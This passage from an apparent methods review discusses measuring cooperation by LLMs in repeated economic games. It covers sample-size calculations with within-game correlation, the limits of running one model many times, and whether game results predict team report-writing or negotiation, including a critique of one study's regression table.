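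None of the tests can separate recall from the effects of post-training, since a model could have learned a stable, context-dependent habit during either pretraining or post-training. Separating them still requires comparing base models with their post-trained versions.

### How many games are enough?

Suppose a safety team wants to know whether a new version of a model cooperates less than the old one. It wants an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm if nothing has changed. The number of independent choices it needs from each version is

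n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²
= 7.85 × (0.25 + 0.24) / 0.01 ≈ 385.

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two cooperation rates, 1.96 corresponds to the 5 per cent risk and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance.

Ten-round games would supply 385 choices in 39 games, but the choices within a game are not independent. If cooperation breaks down in round 2, the next eight rounds may all be defections for the same reason. With m rounds per game and a correlation of ρ between choices in the same game, the team has to multiply the number of choices by

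1 + (m − 1)ρ = 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5.

The comparison then needs about 2,100 choices, or 210 games, from each version. If every game were all cooperation or all defection, ρ would be 1 and the comparison would need 385 games from each version. When two copies of the model play each other, their choices are also correlated, so counting both players does not double the evidence.

The team won't know ρ in advance but can estimate it from a pilot. When analysing the results, it can avoid relying on a single value of ρ by repeatedly drawing whole games at random from its data and recalculating each result, as Pechon-Elkins and Chun did for some of theirs. The spread of the recalculated results shows how uncertain the original result is.

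Testing a twin takes more data, because the twin has to reproduce a change in people's behaviour. Suppose raising δ increases cooperation by 20 points among people and by 10 among LLMs. Detecting that 10-point difference requires estimating four cooperation rates, each with its own error. If all four are near 50 per cent, each estimate needs about 785 independent choices, or 430 games with the same length and correlation.

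Failing to find a difference does not establish a match, because a small experiment can miss a large difference. To claim that two rates are within 10 points of each other, researchers should show that the whole 90 per cent confidence interval for the difference lies within that margin. If the rates are both exactly 50 per cent, an 80 per cent chance of success requires

(1.645 + 1.28)² × (0.25 + 0.25) / 0.01 ≈ 428

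independent choices from each group, or about 235 games.

### Why repeated samples are not different subjects

These calculations give the number of times to run one model, but repeated runs are not a sample of different subjects. A thousand games with one version of Claude can measure very precisely how often that version cooperates under one prompt, but cannot show how much individuals differ. For any claim about LLMs in general, those games are a sample of one model. At a temperature of zero, all thousand games against the same script could be nearly identical.

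Suppose cooperation rates vary between models with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and a researcher tests ten models chosen at random. Even if each model plays so many games that its own rate is known exactly, the estimated average for LLMs has a standard error of 20/√10, or about 6 points. The researcher can reduce this error only by testing more models, and adding models from the same developer may reduce it less than adding unrelated ones, because they share training data and methods.

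### Do results from games carry over to other settings?

Even a precise result from a matrix game, in which a small table gives the payoffs for every pair of choices, may be a poor guide to how a model behaves elsewhere. *Do people expect different behavior from large language models* (2026) describes this as a general concern about economic games. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026), a study of LLM negotiators, notes that classical game models leave out reasoning in ordinary language and the many issues a negotiation can involve. Affonso says nobody has tested whether the pattern in the 38 games holds in natural-language negotiation.

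The most direct evidence on joint work comes from Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens (2026), in *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows*. They had 41 open-weight models play six group games, then tested each model in four teams of two or three copies. The copies in a team took turns analysing a dataset and writing a scientific report, with a shared budget of between $0.50 and $10. An LLM judge scored the reports from 0 to 1 for accuracy, quality and completeness.

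The table shows how the scores changed with a one-standard-deviation increase in five of the game measures, after controlling for general ability and the other games.

| Behaviour in the game | Accuracy | Quality | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes more effort when the lowest effort limits everyone's reward | +0.019 | −0.039 | −0.096 |
| Takes more from a shared pool to improve its own part of a joint product | −0.023 | −0.162 | −0.232 |
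| Takes more from a shared resource | −0.065 | +0.651 | +0.043 (could be chance) |
| Takes more from the same resource when players can punish each other | +0.020 | −0.520 | +0.311 |
| Contributes more to its own group | −0.052 | +0.151 | −0.268 |

Kumar and colleagues conclude that cooperative behaviour in games robustly predicts performance in teamwork. The table supports a weaker conclusion, because models that contributed more to their group wrote less accurate and less complete reports, and models that took more from the shared resource wrote higher-quality reports.

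The three scores agree in direction only in the joint-product game, and taking fewer tokens there isn't always cooperative. With two groups of five, the project succeeds if everyone takes 6 tokens but fails if everyone takes 5. A model that takes 4 saves tokens but makes the project fail, and one that takes 8 wastes tokens.

The estimates of +0.651 and −0.520 are suspiciously large for scores that run from 0 to 1. They come from two versions of the same game, and models that take a lot in one probably do so in the other, which makes their effects hard to separate. The uncertainty is also probably greater than the paper reports, because game behaviour varies only between the 41 models. The main formula has no term for other differences between the models and treats 3,473 combinations of model and working conditions as separate evidence.

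One part of the study tests carry-over more directly because it varies the prompt rather than the model. Prompting models to think about what others might know or want moved their play closer to the best outcome for the group. The same kind of prompt made the reports slightly more complete but had no clear effect on accuracy or quality.

What players say in conversation may be a poor guide to their moves. *Words or Deeds?* (2026) studied people who talked with AI agents while playing repeated games with them. When people announced a decision, they said they would cooperate 96 per cent of the time, but they then defected in 27.6 per cent of those cases. Of all defections, 47.6 per cent came right after a promise to cooperate. A researcher who judged cooperation from the conversation alone would have misread many of these people, so an experiment with dialogue has to record both the conversation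 and the moves.

*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* gives the clearest example of a result that holds in both settings. Base models predicted people's behavior better than aligned models did, both in repeated matrix games and in the later rounds of games with free-form messages. But that result doesn't show how the models themselves would behave, and the people in the message-based games were interacting with LLMs.

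None of these studies had both people and LLMs play the matrix games and do the longer task. Researchers who ran such an experiment could use each model's play in the games to predict how it would negotiate, register those predictions, and check them on models that weren't used to develop the prediction method. Doing the same with people would show whether the games predict human behavior any better than they predict LLM behavior.
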